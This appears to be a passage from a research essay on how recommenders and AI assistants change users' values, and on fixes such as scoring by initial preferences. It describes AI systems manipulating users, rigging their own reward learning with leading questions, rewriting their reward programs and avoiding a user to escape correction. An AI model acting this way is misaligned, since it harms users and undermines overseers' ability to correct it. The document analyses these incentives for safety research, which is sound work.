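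Yao's own paper also presents a framework, in which "alignment drift" means a change in the assistant. In its main example, which is imagined, an exhausted employee tells her assistant that she will not finish a report tonight. Earlier conversations have shown that she fears for her job, so the assistant treats her refusal as a request for an easier way to write the report and keeps pressing until she gives in. Yao argues that the user's latest message counts for less as the record of past conversations grows, and that the assistant settles on whatever keeps the user talking. The paper offers no data for either claim.

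The assistant in this scene isn't clearly wrong. The employee does want to keep her job, just as Alice wanted to eat better. An assistant that remembers what a person cared about last month can hold her to it, and she may experience this as help or as pressure. Here, memory leads the assistant to put her earlier wishes ahead of her present ones, whereas a sycophantic assistant would do the opposite.

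The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues shows that the effect of a single conversation mostly fades, while the frameworks predict that the effects of many conversations build up. Both could be true. If one conversation leaves a change of 1.9 points after several months, ten might leave no more than that because the later ones repeat what the user has already heard, or they might leave 19 if each adds as much as the first. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for future research. Sharma and colleagues couldn't address it because they did not follow users from one conversation to the next. An assistant with a memory might come closer to 19 points than a series of strangers would, since it can repeat an argument before its effect has faded and leave out points that failed to convince the user.

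## The proposal to fix the AI's model of a person's initial values

A system trained on clicks or ratings can gain by changing people, because the people it has changed supply the later clicks and ratings. An obvious remedy is to find out what a person values at the start and to score everything the system does by those values from then on. The argument for this has three steps:

1. A system learns to change its users because its reward depends on what the changed users do.
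2. If its reward depended on their initial values instead, it would gain nothing by changing them.
3. It would therefore leave their values alone.

The last step most needs testing, because a system that gains nothing by changing people might still change them. The second step is sound only if designers meet some conditions that are easy to overlook.

### Scoring by initial preferences

Carroll and colleagues call this objective initial reward:

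R_{θ_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{θ_0}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + … + R_{θ_0}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

It differs from real-time reward only in the subscripts on R, which stay at θ_0 however the person changes.

The strong-left user in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, whose chance of clicking starts at 0.40 for left-wing posts and 0.10 for right-wing ones, shows what difference this makes. If each right-wing post again multiplies the first figure by 1.1, up to the cap of 0.75, the expected totals over 30 steps are:

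| Posts shown | Actual clicks | Clicks predicted from her initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 30 left-wing | 12 | 12 |
| 7 right-wing, then 23 left-wing | 17.95 | 9.9 |

A system that gets a point for each actual click scores higher if it shows the user right-wing posts to harden her views. Under initial reward, a left-wing post scores 0.40 however partisan she has become, so the system loses 0.30 points with each right-wing post and never recovers them. Showing her those posts would lower its total score even if she reacted far more strongly or the system counted thousands of steps.

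Initial reward would also change how developers train Alice's assistant. It scores each answer by the standards she held before reading it, so it favours "Stick to your plan" over the reassurance about the burger, which she later rated higher.

### The path that the proposal cuts

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, put forward a version of this idea for recommenders. They start from a causal influence diagram that treats the whole series of recommendations as one decision. As in Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram, a recommender that earns its reward from actual clicks can increase it by two routes:

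posts → clicks

posts → influenced opinions → clicks

Everitt and colleagues want to keep the upper route and close the lower one. They propose to reward the system for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. The diagram then contains

posts → predicted clicks ← model of original opinions

posts → influenced opinions

The user still reads the posts, so they still affect her opinions. But there is no longer an arrow from her influenced opinions to the reward, so influencing them doesn't increase the system's reward.

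*Agent Incentives* also gives an exact test for whether a system has an instrumental control incentive, the narrower notion that Russell's hypothesis needs. Let U be the reward, X the user's opinions and d an alternative post. U_{X_d} is the reward that the system would get for the post it really shows if the user had the opinions that d would have given her. The system has the incentive if, whichever optimal policy it follows,

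E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

where E stands for the expected value, given what the system has observed. For the strong-left user, let the real post be left-wing and the alternative right-wing. If the system earns a point per actual click, U averages 0.40, while U_{X_d} averages 0.44, because the right-wing post would have hardened her views. The two differ, so the incentive exists. If the system earns predicted clicks, both are 0.40 and the incentive is gone.

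Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a path of arrows from the decision, through the variable in question, to the reward. The incentive's strength could still be zero when there is a path, but without one there is no incentive, regardless of how strongly the variables affect one another. Designers can therefore rule out the incentive without measuring how easily posts change people, which proved difficult in the field experiments.

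Under this proposal, the system still has an incentive to increase predicted clicks, so it selects posts that the user would originally have wanted. It gets no reward for making her more partisan, more emotional or easier to predict. In this version, it also gets no reward for keeping her the same, because the predicted clicks don't depend on what happens to her. Krueger and colleagues often prefer a system of this kind.

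Carroll and colleagues say that initial reward removes "direct" influence incentives, where changing the person is the means to more reward. Everitt and colleagues' definition leaves out side effects, so the guarantee covers only rewarded changes.

### What the click predictor has to leave out

The guarantee also depends on where the predictions come from. Everitt and colleagues warn that the model must predict whether the original user would click, without including the effects of posts she has read since. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered only that post.

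Ordinary click records would not be enough to fix the model to a user's initial values. Suppose a platform has records of many strong-left users, some of whom saw seven right-wing posts before a left-wing one. The users who saw the right-wing posts first clicked on the left-wing post about 75 per cent of the time, and the others about 40 per cent. A predictor that learns from these records and accounts for earlier posts will give a left-wing post a click probability of 0.40 at the start of a session and 0.75 after seven right-wing posts. The recommender can then get 17.95 predicted clicks by hardening a user's views, just as it could with actual clicks.

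In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed that the diagram in *Agent Incentives* cannot reveal this mistake. Tom Everitt co-wrote both papers. They test whether a system influences something in a goal-directed way by asking whether it would act differently if its actions had different effects. A mouse that runs right to reach cheese passes if it would learn to run left once the cheese was moved there. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

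To apply the test to a recommender, suppose opposing posts began to soften people's views instead of hardening them. If the predictor learned from ordinary records, the new records would change its predictions, and the recommender trained on those predictions would choose different posts. So the recommender's policy depends on how posts change people, even though the diagram has no path from influenced opinions to reward. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can read such a system as influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

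Kenton and colleagues think *Agent Incentives* probably intended a different way of building the predictor, one that avoids the problem. But the same diagram fits both methods, so they trust this kind of diagram only when the rules governing the other parts of the system, including the predictor, do not depend on one another. A designer who wants the guarantee has to check the training data as well as the objective.

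### A frozen estimate or a frozen target

"Fixing" a person's initial values can mean fixing the AI's estimate of them or fixing what it is trying to estimate.

With a fixed model, developers measure the person's values once and never revise the result. If Alice's assistant took "help me eat better" to mean avoiding fat, when her doctor had told her to avoid salt, it will keep refusing to order avocados for as long as she uses it.

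With a frozen target, the assistant always aims at what Alice valued at the start, but it can keep learning what that was. If she explains that salt was the problem all along, it corrects its mistake. In symbols, it maximises

Σ_θ P(θ_0 = θ | evidence so far) × (total reward under R_θ)

The sum runs over every preference state she might have had at the start. New evidence changes the probabilities but not θ_0 itself.

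People often understand what they want from a system only implicitly, so they cannot write down a reward function for it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes learning a reward function from interaction with the user, then optimising it by reinforcement learning. The resulting estimate of what the user wants is frozen if developers do the learning once and then stop, but can change if they continue it.

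Carroll and colleagues treat this as a case of initial reward, but they call that only "one possible interpretation". The approach allows learning to continue after optimising begins. A reward model also does not always capture the preferences a person had before the system acted on her. If developers build it from ratings that Alice gave after reading persuasive answers, it preserves the standards that those answers produced.

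A frozen target can correct errors, but unlike a frozen estimate, it requires a theory of how people change. Suppose a user clicks on 58 per cent of left-wing posts after the system has shown her seven right-wing ones. A system that ignored the effect of those posts would infer that she was strongly left-wing from the start. With the factor of 1.1, though, a moderate-left user would have risen from 0.30 to 0.58 by then, while a strong-left user would have reached the cap of 0.75, so her clicks suggest that she started as a moderate. To infer this, the system must account for how much it has changed her.

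### Learning that the system cannot steer

A system that learns its goal while pursuing it may try to learn whichever goal is easiest to reach. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that such a system may manipulate the learning process, refuse to learn, or make choices that are worse than an alternative under every goal it might have.

Suppose Alice's assistant thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she values health over comfort, and that comfort is easier to provide. If it asks an unbiased question that reveals which she values more, it should expect to become certain of health 70 per cent of the time and of comfort 30 per cent of the time, so its average probability for health stays at 70 per cent. But it could instead ask "You deserve a treat, don't you?", to which 90 per cent of people say yes whatever they value. If it treats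 yes as proof that she values comfort and no as proof that she values health, its average probability for health falls to 10 per cent, and it will usually pursue the easier goal.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "unriggable" if the system cannot steer it towards a reward function that is easier to optimise. They call it "uninfluenceable" if it works by learning facts about the environment. An assistant with an uninfluenceable process would recognise that the leading question gets a yes either way, learn nothing from the answer and stay at 70 per cent. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, and the reverse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough.

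A person's initial values suit this approach well, because nothing an assistant does today can change what Alice wanted last year. The assistant can still learn what she wanted, provided that it interprets the evidence correctly.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to build such learners. The first, direct learning, treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and everything the user does as evidence about it. Under certain assumptions, the system's only reason to interfere with this evidence is to make it more informative. Such interference is mostly welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that a system might forcefully interrogate the user to find out what she wants.

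Direct learning also depends heavily on the rule that links behaviour to values. The system never observes the intended reward function, so it can't learn this rule from experience, and the designer has to supply it. Designers often assume that people pursue their goals more or less rationally. This assumption fails for behaviour that the system has distorted, such as the clicks of the moderate-left user above.

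The other design uses a counterfactual policy. The designer picks a cautious policy in advance, and the system works out what reward function the user would have given it if it had followed that policy. It then optimises that function while acting differently from the cautious policy. This design needs no rule linking behaviour to values, because the system can learn how users give corrections by observing them. But it may ignore a correction the user actually makes if she would not have made it under the cautious policy. It also does not strictly target her initial values, since she might have changed her mind under the cautious policy too.

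### Ignoring future changes of goal

Everitt and colleagues study these designs as ways to prevent reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward. Most of the designs come from earlier work, and Everitt and colleagues establish the assumptions under which each one works. They illustrate the problem with a small simulated world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward program mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds. Visiting the user corrects the program, but the agent can also rewrite it by stepping on certain squares.

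An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent that found the best policy would rewrite its reward program to reward both, then collect both. To prevent this, the designers can have the agent evaluate future states with its present reward program. Let Θ_t be the program in force at step t. At step k, the agent then maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over future steps instead of the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), so it would gain nothing by changing the program to reward everything.

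The outcome depends on whether the agent expects a change of program to change its own behaviour. An agent that expects this predicts that it would stop collecting rocks once corrected, so it avoids the user, stays off the squares and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues call an agent "time-inconsistency-ignoring" if it plans as though it would keep following its present program whatever happened. Such an agent has no reason to avoid the user or step on the squares, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

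This design resembles initial reward, except that the agent updates its goal whenever someone corrects the program. It ignores future updates only when planning. Initial reward results if k stays at zero. Designers who want an assistant to protect Alice's first instruction from accidents might prefer the agent that guards its program, while those who want her to be able to correct the assistant should prefer the one that ignores future changes when it plans.

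### Why most of these remedies do not transfer to recommenders

Everitt and colleagues suggest that social media algorithms are already tampering with their reward process if they alter users' emotions to get more likes. Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree, and the disagreement affects which remedies can work. A recommender's reward function is a program that gives, say, one point per click, and recommendations don't change that program. The user is part of the environment, and her opinions are part of the transition function because they determine what happens after the system shows her a post. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore classify user tampering as "transition tampering".

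It follows that freezing a recommender's reward function achieves nothing by itself. Designers have to change what the function counts.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also argue that three of the remedies for reward tampering cannot be applied to recommender systems. These remedies are the agent that guards its present program, direct learning, and the counterfactual design, and all three rely on an assumption called uninformativity. Roughly, the assumption is that the hidden thing the system is learning about must not help to predict what happens next in the world. Whether the designers prefer rocks or diamonds doesn't affect how a rock moves, but a user's opinions strongly affect whether she clicks, and her clicks are part of the record the recommender uses. If designers removed her responses from the record to satisfy the assumption, the system could no longer connect its recommendations with their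 results, so it would not learn to recommend anything.

The agent that ignores future changes does not need this assumption. To adapt it to recommender systems, designers build an explicit model of what the user likes, then reward the recommender for the engagement this model predicts. This is the predicted-clicks proposal from *Agent Incentives*, and Kasirzadeh and Evans consider it the most promising of the four.

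The reward-tampering paper's result for this agent, however, still requires the reward function to be "private", meaning that it has no direct effect on the world. A user's opinions would also fail this condition, because they affect what she clicks on. A stored model of her initial opinions meets it, because the model can affect her only through the posts the system selects. The remedy also applies to recommender systems because it calculates reward from this stored model instead of from the user's current opinions.

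The same reasoning may support using the user's initial values as a fixed target. Without uninformativity, a system could have an incentive to provoke reactions from the user to predict her next ones. If the reward depends only on the posts and her initial values, predicting her clicks only helps the system learn those values. This is an inference from the diagrams, not a result in either paper. The system would still have an incentive to provoke reactions that reveal her initial values.

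Kasirzadeh and Evans also ask how anyone would build a sufficiently detailed model of a user's preferences. The two students in their example clicked on the same articles for different reasons. A model based on those clicks would assign both students the same initial values, so it would be wrong about at least one of them before the system recommended anything further.

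## Why a fixed model does not prevent drift

If a recommender scores posts by a stored model of its user's initial opinions, changing those opinions does not raise the scores. But the posts, other people and events still influence the user, so her values may drift anyway. The system may also lock in values she would otherwise have revised. And if the stored model is wrong about her initial opinions, the system will serve values she never had.

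### Side effects of a frozen system

The user in the earlier example has an interest of 0.55 in topic A and 0.45 in topic B, and she grows a little fonder of whichever topic she sees. If the designers freeze these two numbers and have the system score every recommendation by them, topic A always scores higher, so the system recommends A every time. After 20 recommendations, her actual interest is 0.84 in A and 0.16 in B, the same as without the frozen model.

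Her preferences have drifted, although the system gained nothing from it. Its score over the 20 steps is 20 × 0.55 = 11 whether or not she changes. She clicks about 14 times, but the extra clicks do not count toward the score. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, freezing the model removes the system's incentive to change her preferences but gives it no incentive to preserve them.

The fix does change the system's choices if a click on B is worth 1.2 times as much as a click on A. A system that counted actual clicks over 20 steps would show B every time, which would raise the user's interest in B from 0.45 to 0.80. With frozen preferences, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.54 at every step, so the system always shows A and raises her interest in A from 0.55 to 0.84. The fix prevents a rewarded increase of 0.35 in her interest in B, but as a side effect it increases her interest in A by 0.29.

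To keep her interests steady, they would also have to change how the system picks topics. Suppose it chose A at random with probability 0.55 and B otherwise. Whenever her interest in A moved away from 0.55, it would on average return, and it would typically stay within about 0.08 of that figure. Freezing the probability helps here, because one that followed her current interest would eventually drift to one extreme or the other. However, this system would no longer maximise initial reward, because it sometimes shows B, which always scores lower than A.

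Freezing the model of a user's values can also remove the protection against clickbait that real-time reward provides when a recommender looks several steps ahead. Under initial reward, the system scores every headline by the preferences the user had before clickbait disappointed her. In the clickbait example of Carroll and colleagues, the best policy is then to show her clickbait at every step, however far ahead the system looks, because the objective doesn't account for her loss of trust.

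People who try to remove direct incentives usually assume that accidental changes do less harm than rewarded ones. According to Carroll and colleagues, Farquhar and others made this assumption explicit in a 2022 paper, calling it "stability", and used a simulated recommender to show that it can fail. Stability is also hard to check in advance. In the toy example, it depends on how quickly the user grows fond of what she sees, and freezing the model was supposed to make that speed irrelevant.

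### Changing people to satisfy their initial values

An AI with a frozen model of a person's initial values can also still be rewarded for influencing that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man, Derek, who wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy. He does not pursue this, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike that life.

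An assistant that maximises initial reward encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one. This is a success by his initial standards, but each step is worth −10 by the standards he has afterwards. The assistant would do the same if that figure were −1,000, because its score does not include his later standards.

This incentive survives the fix because Derek's ambition is about his own life, so the assistant can satisfy it only through him:

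encouragement → Derek's motivation → Derek writes poetry → score by his initial ambition

Freezing the model of Derek's initial values fixes the standard for judging the outcome, but the assistant still affects that outcome through Derek. The guarantee from Everitt and colleagues covers a recommender rewarded for what it shows people, but not an assistant rewarded for what its user goes on to do.

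Derek's dislike of poetry is a by-product, since the assistant would encourage him just as much if he were going to love it. In another example by Carroll and colleagues, which they admit is rather implausible, the assistant changes a man's preference in order to satisfy his original one. The man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. If the assistant makes him anxious enough about dehydration, he will aim for three units and drink two.

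| What the assistant does | His target | What he drinks | Score by his initial target | Score by his target at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Makes him anxious | 3 | 2 | 0 | −5 |

Under the initial reward function, the system scores better by making him anxious. He then drinks exactly as much as he originally wanted to, but he worries about it and still misses his new target.

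In both examples, real-time reward, the original objective, would have led the assistant to leave the man alone, so the fix introduced the influence. The same could happen whenever someone asks for help with a goal that depends on their own effort, such as learning a language or getting fit. For example, Alice asked her assistant to help her eat better, and frightening her about food might be the quickest way to do it.

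Carroll and colleagues think it undesirable to keep someone constantly unhappy for the sake of a goal he no longer has. A defender of the fix could answer that Derek had wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy. That may justify what the assistant did to him, but his values still drifted, contrary to the third step of the argument for the fix.

### Locking a person in

When an AI system could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, initial reward led it to leave him alone, but only because he began in his natural state. Suppose instead that he already believes in conspiracies when the developers record his preferences. The payoffs, again taken from the mathematically identical example of the personal trainer, are:

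| Action | Score by natural Bob | Score by Bob the believer |
|---|---|---|
| Expose him to conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
| Leave him alone | 10 | −100 |

Initial reward now uses only the right-hand column, so the system exposes Bob at every step. This counts as influence even though he stays the same, because without the system he would have returned to his natural state by the next step.

Carroll and colleagues then suppose that Bob returns to his natural state by chance. He wants the system to stop, but the frozen system still scores its actions by the believer's standards, so it converts him again. With only one step left, a system using real-time reward would leave him alone, because that scores 10 and converting him scores −100. The frozen system would still convert him, because it scores that at 100 and leaving him alone at −100.

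A therapy chatbot is a less contrived example. Its developers train a personal reward model on the current preferences of a user, Charlie, and then use simulated conversations to train the chatbot to score highly on that model over the long run. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot will tend to encourage them, even if he would later have come to question them. People often see a therapist to change how they think and react, and a system that serves only their initial standards defeats that purpose.

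The predicted-clicks proposal gave the system no reward for keeping the user's values unchanged. The system does get such a reward if her later choices affect the score, because a user who keeps her initial values will go on acting on them. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a cooking game in which a robot and a person make soup together. The person can put onions into pots or deliver finished soups, and doing either job makes her like that job more. At the start she cares only about delivering soups and about the team's points.

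Suppose she wanders into a corner of the kitchen and sees that she could drop an onion into a pot on her way back. This would take almost no time and would help the team. But it would also leave her liking both jobs equally, so she would spend more of the game on onions, which are worth nothing under her initial preferences. A robot that maximises initial reward therefore has an incentive to block her path to the pot and stop her from trying something she might come to enjoy. The incentive is small, since a finished dish earns 25 points and a delivery that she likes earns at most one.

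### Locking in a society

Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", a term they adapted from "value lock-in". Writers such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill use the older term for the possibility that advanced AI might fix a whole society's values in place. Carroll and colleagues point out that lock-in of individuals and of societies could overlap if enough people used such systems for long enough.

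*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models how this might happen. Each simulated person has an AI assistant with a model of that person's values. A person's values change partly at random. They also move towards their neighbours' values, the values that best suit current conditions, and the assistant's model of them. The researchers assume this last pull because people who rely on a consistent and convincing assistant may take on the values it expresses. Conditions also keep changing, so everyone's values are always somewhat out of date.

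The assistant's model of its user is not quite frozen. At each step, it moves a fraction λ of the way towards her present values. For one person whose conditions change at a constant speed, the number of steps by which her values trail behind is

(α + λ) / (λ × w)

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull and w is how strongly her own experience pulls her towards the values that suit her conditions. With the researchers' default values of 0.1 for α and 0.05 for w, the formula gives:

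| Assistant | Steps behind |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Model updates fully at each step (λ = 1) | 22 |
| Default rate (λ = 0.1) | 40 |
| Slow updating (λ = 0.01) | 220 |

If λ is zero, the model is fully frozen. Under the same equations, the user's values end up moving at a third of the speed of conditions, so she keeps falling further behind instead of settling at a fixed distance. Her values still move because her own experience counts, but the assistant holds her back more and more.

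Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "trust trap". In their model, people use an assistant more when its values resemble their own. If the user's and the assistant's values become outdated together, the user notices no mismatch and keeps using it. After a large and sudden change in conditions, simulated people whose assistants strongly influenced their values stayed badly adapted for a long time and kept using the assistants heavily.

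The effect grows if institutions respond to what people value. People who change slowly then slow the institutions down, which gives people less reason to change. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". If institutions follow people as strongly as people learn from experience, then by their formula society changes at half the speed of the outside pressure without assistants, at a third with default assistants and at a twelfth with slow ones. With fully frozen assistants, the equations imply that change eventually stops.

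Many of today's assistants are static in a related sense. They reflect what people preferred when developers collected their judgements, but users and the world keep changing. The values may not even come from the users. If developers write the values themselves, an extension of the model suggests that the assistants would also draw different subcultures towards a common centre, even if people had little effect on one another.

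These results are not evidence about real people. The researchers built the pull towards past values into the model, so simulated people's values were bound to change more slowly, and nobody has measured how strong such a pull is. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the effect of a single persuasive conversation wore off within months, though an assistant in daily use would renew its effect. The simulated people also never die or have children, whereas real societies change partly because new generations replace old ones. The model does show that, under its assumptions, the harm depends heavily on how fast the assistant updates and is worst when it never updates.

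It also assumes that new conditions call for better values. As Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, a society might instead be losing its respect for human rights, and assistants anchored to its past values could then help preserve that respect. But the same assistants would also slow moral progress, so they would hinder a society that was abolishing slavery as well as one that was bringing it back.

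### Retraining on altered values

Designers could respond to lock-in by measuring the user's values again from time to time, but even an accurate new measurement would include changes the system had caused. In the toy example, suppose they measure again after 20 recommendations, find that the user's interest in topic A is 0.84, and freeze that number. The system goes on recommending A, and after 20 more recommendations her interest in A is 0.94.

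Retraining also makes it hard to see how weak the original reason for choosing A was. When clicks on B were worth 1.2 times as much, the system chose A by only 0.55 to 0.54. After one round of retraining, A leads by 0.84 to 0.19. The new model matches the user's behaviour, so anyone who checked it would conclude that the system had understood her very well.

Bob's case is harder because, as Carroll and colleagues note, the influenced Bob will say he wants to stay as he is when the developers ask for his preferences again. Retraining can free someone from the system's influence if they have come to dislike what it does, as Derek does once he has become an unhappy poet, but not someone whose altered values lead them to approve of the system. In both Bob's case and the toy example, the values have drifted or been held in place, and updating the model then makes those values the new starting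 point.

Repeated retraining can also bring back the reward for changing users. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that picks one item at a time but predicts a long-term measure, such as how long the user will keep watching in the session. YouTube used such a system in 2016. They prove that this recommender converges on the same policy as long-term reinforcement learning if its developers keep retraining it on the results of its own recommendations and its predictions are accurate enough. Real platforms don't fully meet these conditions, but a company that updates its "fixed" model with such data could end up rewarding influence again, even if the model stays fixed between updates.

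### What the snapshot records

The argument so far has assumed that the initial measurement of a person's values is accurate. In practice, developers have only the output of some method for inferring preferences, applied to that person on a particular day. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as this output because they doubt that any method will recover a single true one.

Such methods easily mistake error for preference. For example, they may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. With ordinary training, later data might correct the mistake, but an assistant with a frozen estimate would help him lose for as long as he used it. At first, the system would only be misreading his values, without causing them to drift or locking them in. But if he followed its advice for years, he might well lose interest in winning.

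Temporary states cause a similar problem. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another one, and an assistant using a model frozen at that moment would never serve breakfast. Nobody would build that system, but milder versions are harder to notice. In the personal trainer example, while Diana is tired on the couch, she wants the trainer never to nudge her to exercise, but once she is energised, she wants it always to nudge her, even when she is tired. Under initial reward, the trainer never nudges her if the developers record her preferences on the couch, and always nudges her if they record them after a run.

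The developers could average several measurements to reduce the effect of mood, but this would not reduce the effect of earlier influence, which would be present in every measurement. A 30-year-old who has used social media since she was 13 has no recorded preferences from before the feeds began to affect her. If a feed made her more partisan at 20, a new assistant that learns her values at 30 will treat the partisanship as her own and act on it.

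Choosing an earlier date would not obviously help. Parents, schools and advertisers shaped people's values before recommender feeds existed, and few adults would want an assistant that served the values they had at 13. Carroll and colleagues observe that any objective that scores everything by one chosen set of preferences rests on a moral judgement about which set deserves that role. Initial reward rests on such a judgement too, in favour of whatever the person wanted when the system was switched on. That date is convenient because the system has not yet influenced the person, though many other things already have.

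### Changes from outside

Even when one system's model is fixed, other people, events and other AI systems continue to change the user. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a program that learned to predict car crashes from summer data. Roads will become snowy in winter regardless of what the program does. Similarly, freezing the goals of Alice's assistant does not prevent her from moving in with a vegetarian or losing her job.

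A fixed model also does not restrain Alice's other software. Her video feed may still have an incentive to change her values, even if her assistant behaves well. Natural evolution is defined as whatever would have happened if one particular system had done nothing, so the assistant's designers would count changes caused by another company's feed as part of Alice's natural evolution rather than as a problem.

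The fixed system may also resist such changes even though it has no incentive to. Suppose a friend gets the toy user interested in topic B, and her interest in A falls from 0.55 to 0.30. A one-step recommender that follows her current interest would switch to B. The fixed system keeps showing her A, and after 20 recommendations her interest in A has risen to 0.75. This undoes a change that she and her friend brought about. The same effect would have helped her if the friend had drawn her into something harmful.

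Events such as the good news from Alice's doctor can change her beliefs without changing her values. But θ includes her beliefs, so an assistant that freezes θ₀ also freezes her old belief that burgers endanger her. It will refuse to order one, even though refusing no longer serves the value it is trying to protect.

Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief should not generally count as a change in what a person wants. They suggest that a system could instead evaluate outcomes as she would if she had correct beliefs. This would handle the doctor's news, but the system would have to separate her beliefs from her values, which current preference-learning methods do not do. It would also need some authority on which beliefs are correct. That may be easy to find for a blood test, but it is harder for political and religious beliefs.

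### Static and dynamic alignment

"The assistant should do what Alice wants" can mean two things. Under static alignment, the assistant serves what she wanted at some fixed time. Under dynamic alignment, it serves whatever she wants now, so its goal changes when her wants change.

Static alignment suits people who want protection from their future selves, as Alice did at first. It also requires little monitoring after the first measurement. A dynamic assistant must keep observing its user, which reduces her privacy somewhat, and must decide which of her present wishes to follow when they conflict. Its great advantage is that she can develop without having to work against her software.

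Simple forms of dynamic alignment amount to real-time reward, which brings back the original problem. A compromise is to take the agent that ignores future changes in the user's values when it plans, and have it check those values again at every step.

In Carroll and colleagues' examples, this design still encourages Derek to become a poet, but stops once he is unhappy. It leaves Bob alone if he is in his natural state, but keeps exposing him to conspiracy theories if he is already a believer. So the compromise helps only people who regret how they have changed.

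Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant should reduce its influence on a user when her values fit her conditions badly, and restore it once she has adapted. In a simulated shock, this allowed a user to adapt when a static assistant had prevented her from doing so. The assistant also had to update its model of her values faster. Otherwise, the model stayed close to her old values, and the assistant pulled her back toward them once its influence was restored.

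The proposal requires the assistant to know which values suit her conditions. In a simulation, the programmer supplies them, but in real life people strongly disagree about what they are. The paper acknowledges that a real assistant would have to rely on indirect signals, and that updating quickly could make it swing back and forth.

### What defenders of the fix can reply

One possible fix is to keep each deployment short. If an assistant uses a snapshot for an afternoon and then discards it, outside events have little time to change the user and make the snapshot out of date. The assistant also has no time for slow plans, such as turning Derek into a poet. But side effects can still accumulate across deployments. If the designers measured the toy user's interests before every recommendation, the system would still pick A all 20 times and she would still end at 0.84. Short deployments also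 don't help with clickbait, which takes only one step, or with values that an earlier system has already altered.

A better defence for many ordinary products is to concede all the failures and argue that the stakes are low. A music service stuck on last year's tastes is a nuisance, and few people would mind if a cooking site made them fonder of cooking. This defence is often right, but a general-purpose assistant advises the same person on recipes, marriage and politics, so its designers cannot assume that the stakes are low. Small effects on individuals could also add up to the kind of social stagnation that Tomašev and colleagues describe.

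Designers could also penalize the system for changing the user, which would give it an incentive to avoid side effects and stop pushing Derek. However, penalizing any departure from the user's initial values would make lock-in worse, since it would penalize the therapy chatbot if Charlie got better. It would also preserve any mistakes in the first measurement of those values.

The most attractive reply is to let the user decide when to update the model. Alice could correct a misreading, report her doctor's news or say that she has changed her mind, and no one would have to choose a start date for her. This deals with outdated and badly measured snapshots, and with lock-in when the user wants to escape it. If the assistant ignored future updates when planning, it would also have no direct incentive to obtain or prevent her consent to them.

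Consent works less well when the system has already changed the person who gives it. Bob the believer would refuse any update that made the system leave him alone. The toy user would gladly confirm that she now prefers A. Once her assistant had soothed her into eating badly, Alice would sincerely approve a new model that led it to continue.

People also have to notice when an assistant's picture of their values needs updating. Tomašev and colleagues extend their model to include sycophancy, which makes that picture seem closer to a user's present values than it is. The more sycophantic the assistant, the longer people keep using an outdated picture. A user who feels that her assistant understands her perfectly has little reason to check what it has recorded about her.

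## Which changes of values are legitimate

Most people would want an AI system to leave Bob alone rather than turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Many would also want Diana's AI trainer to get her off the couch, even though she would prefer that it didn't. Yet the two cases are mathematically identical except for their labels.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not determine the right behaviour. Bob's and Diana's cases have the same states, payoffs and transition probabilities, so a rule based only on these must treat them alike. If the AI leaves both alone, Diana stays on the couch, and if it influences both, Bob becomes a believer. Carroll and colleagues assume only for the sake of argument that nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone. But one pair of cases with the same structure and different right answers is enough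 to show that such a rule can't be right in general.

One could reply that the two cases would look different if the model contained everything morally relevant. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that designers could get all of this information from people. The tests of legitimacy that philosophers and AI researchers have proposed can be understood as suggestions about what to add to the model.

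Designers can't avoid the problem by forbidding all influence, since even a recommender with a fixed model can change its users. But influence being unavoidable doesn't make every kind equally acceptable, so the forum post *AI models inherently alter “human values”* goes too far when it concludes that there is no categorical difference between propaganda and videos that match a viewer's original interests.

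### Three people who changed

In a hypothetical case, a fifteen-year-old finds classical music dull and studies it only because her school makes her. Her teacher plays recordings for her, explains what to listen for and talks her into joining the choir, and two years later she loves music.

A man with mild political views reads a feed every evening. It mostly shows him the worst behaviour of the other party's supporters, because he reads those posts to the end. Two years later, he despises those supporters and thinks he used to be naive.

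A lawyer who works eighty hours a week asks a therapist to help him keep it up. The therapist asks him what the work is for. Two years later, he wants to work less and see more of his children.

All three people are glad they changed. Most of us would accept what the teacher and therapist did but object to what the feed did. A good test should explain this difference or give us a reason to change our minds.

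### Approval by the earlier self

The test of whether the earlier self would have approved rejects all three changes. The earlier self seems a trustworthy judge because the influence has not yet affected it. At the start, the feed reader would have said no to despising half the country. But the student would also have said no to becoming a music lover, and the lawyer had asked for help working long hours, not for a wish to work less.

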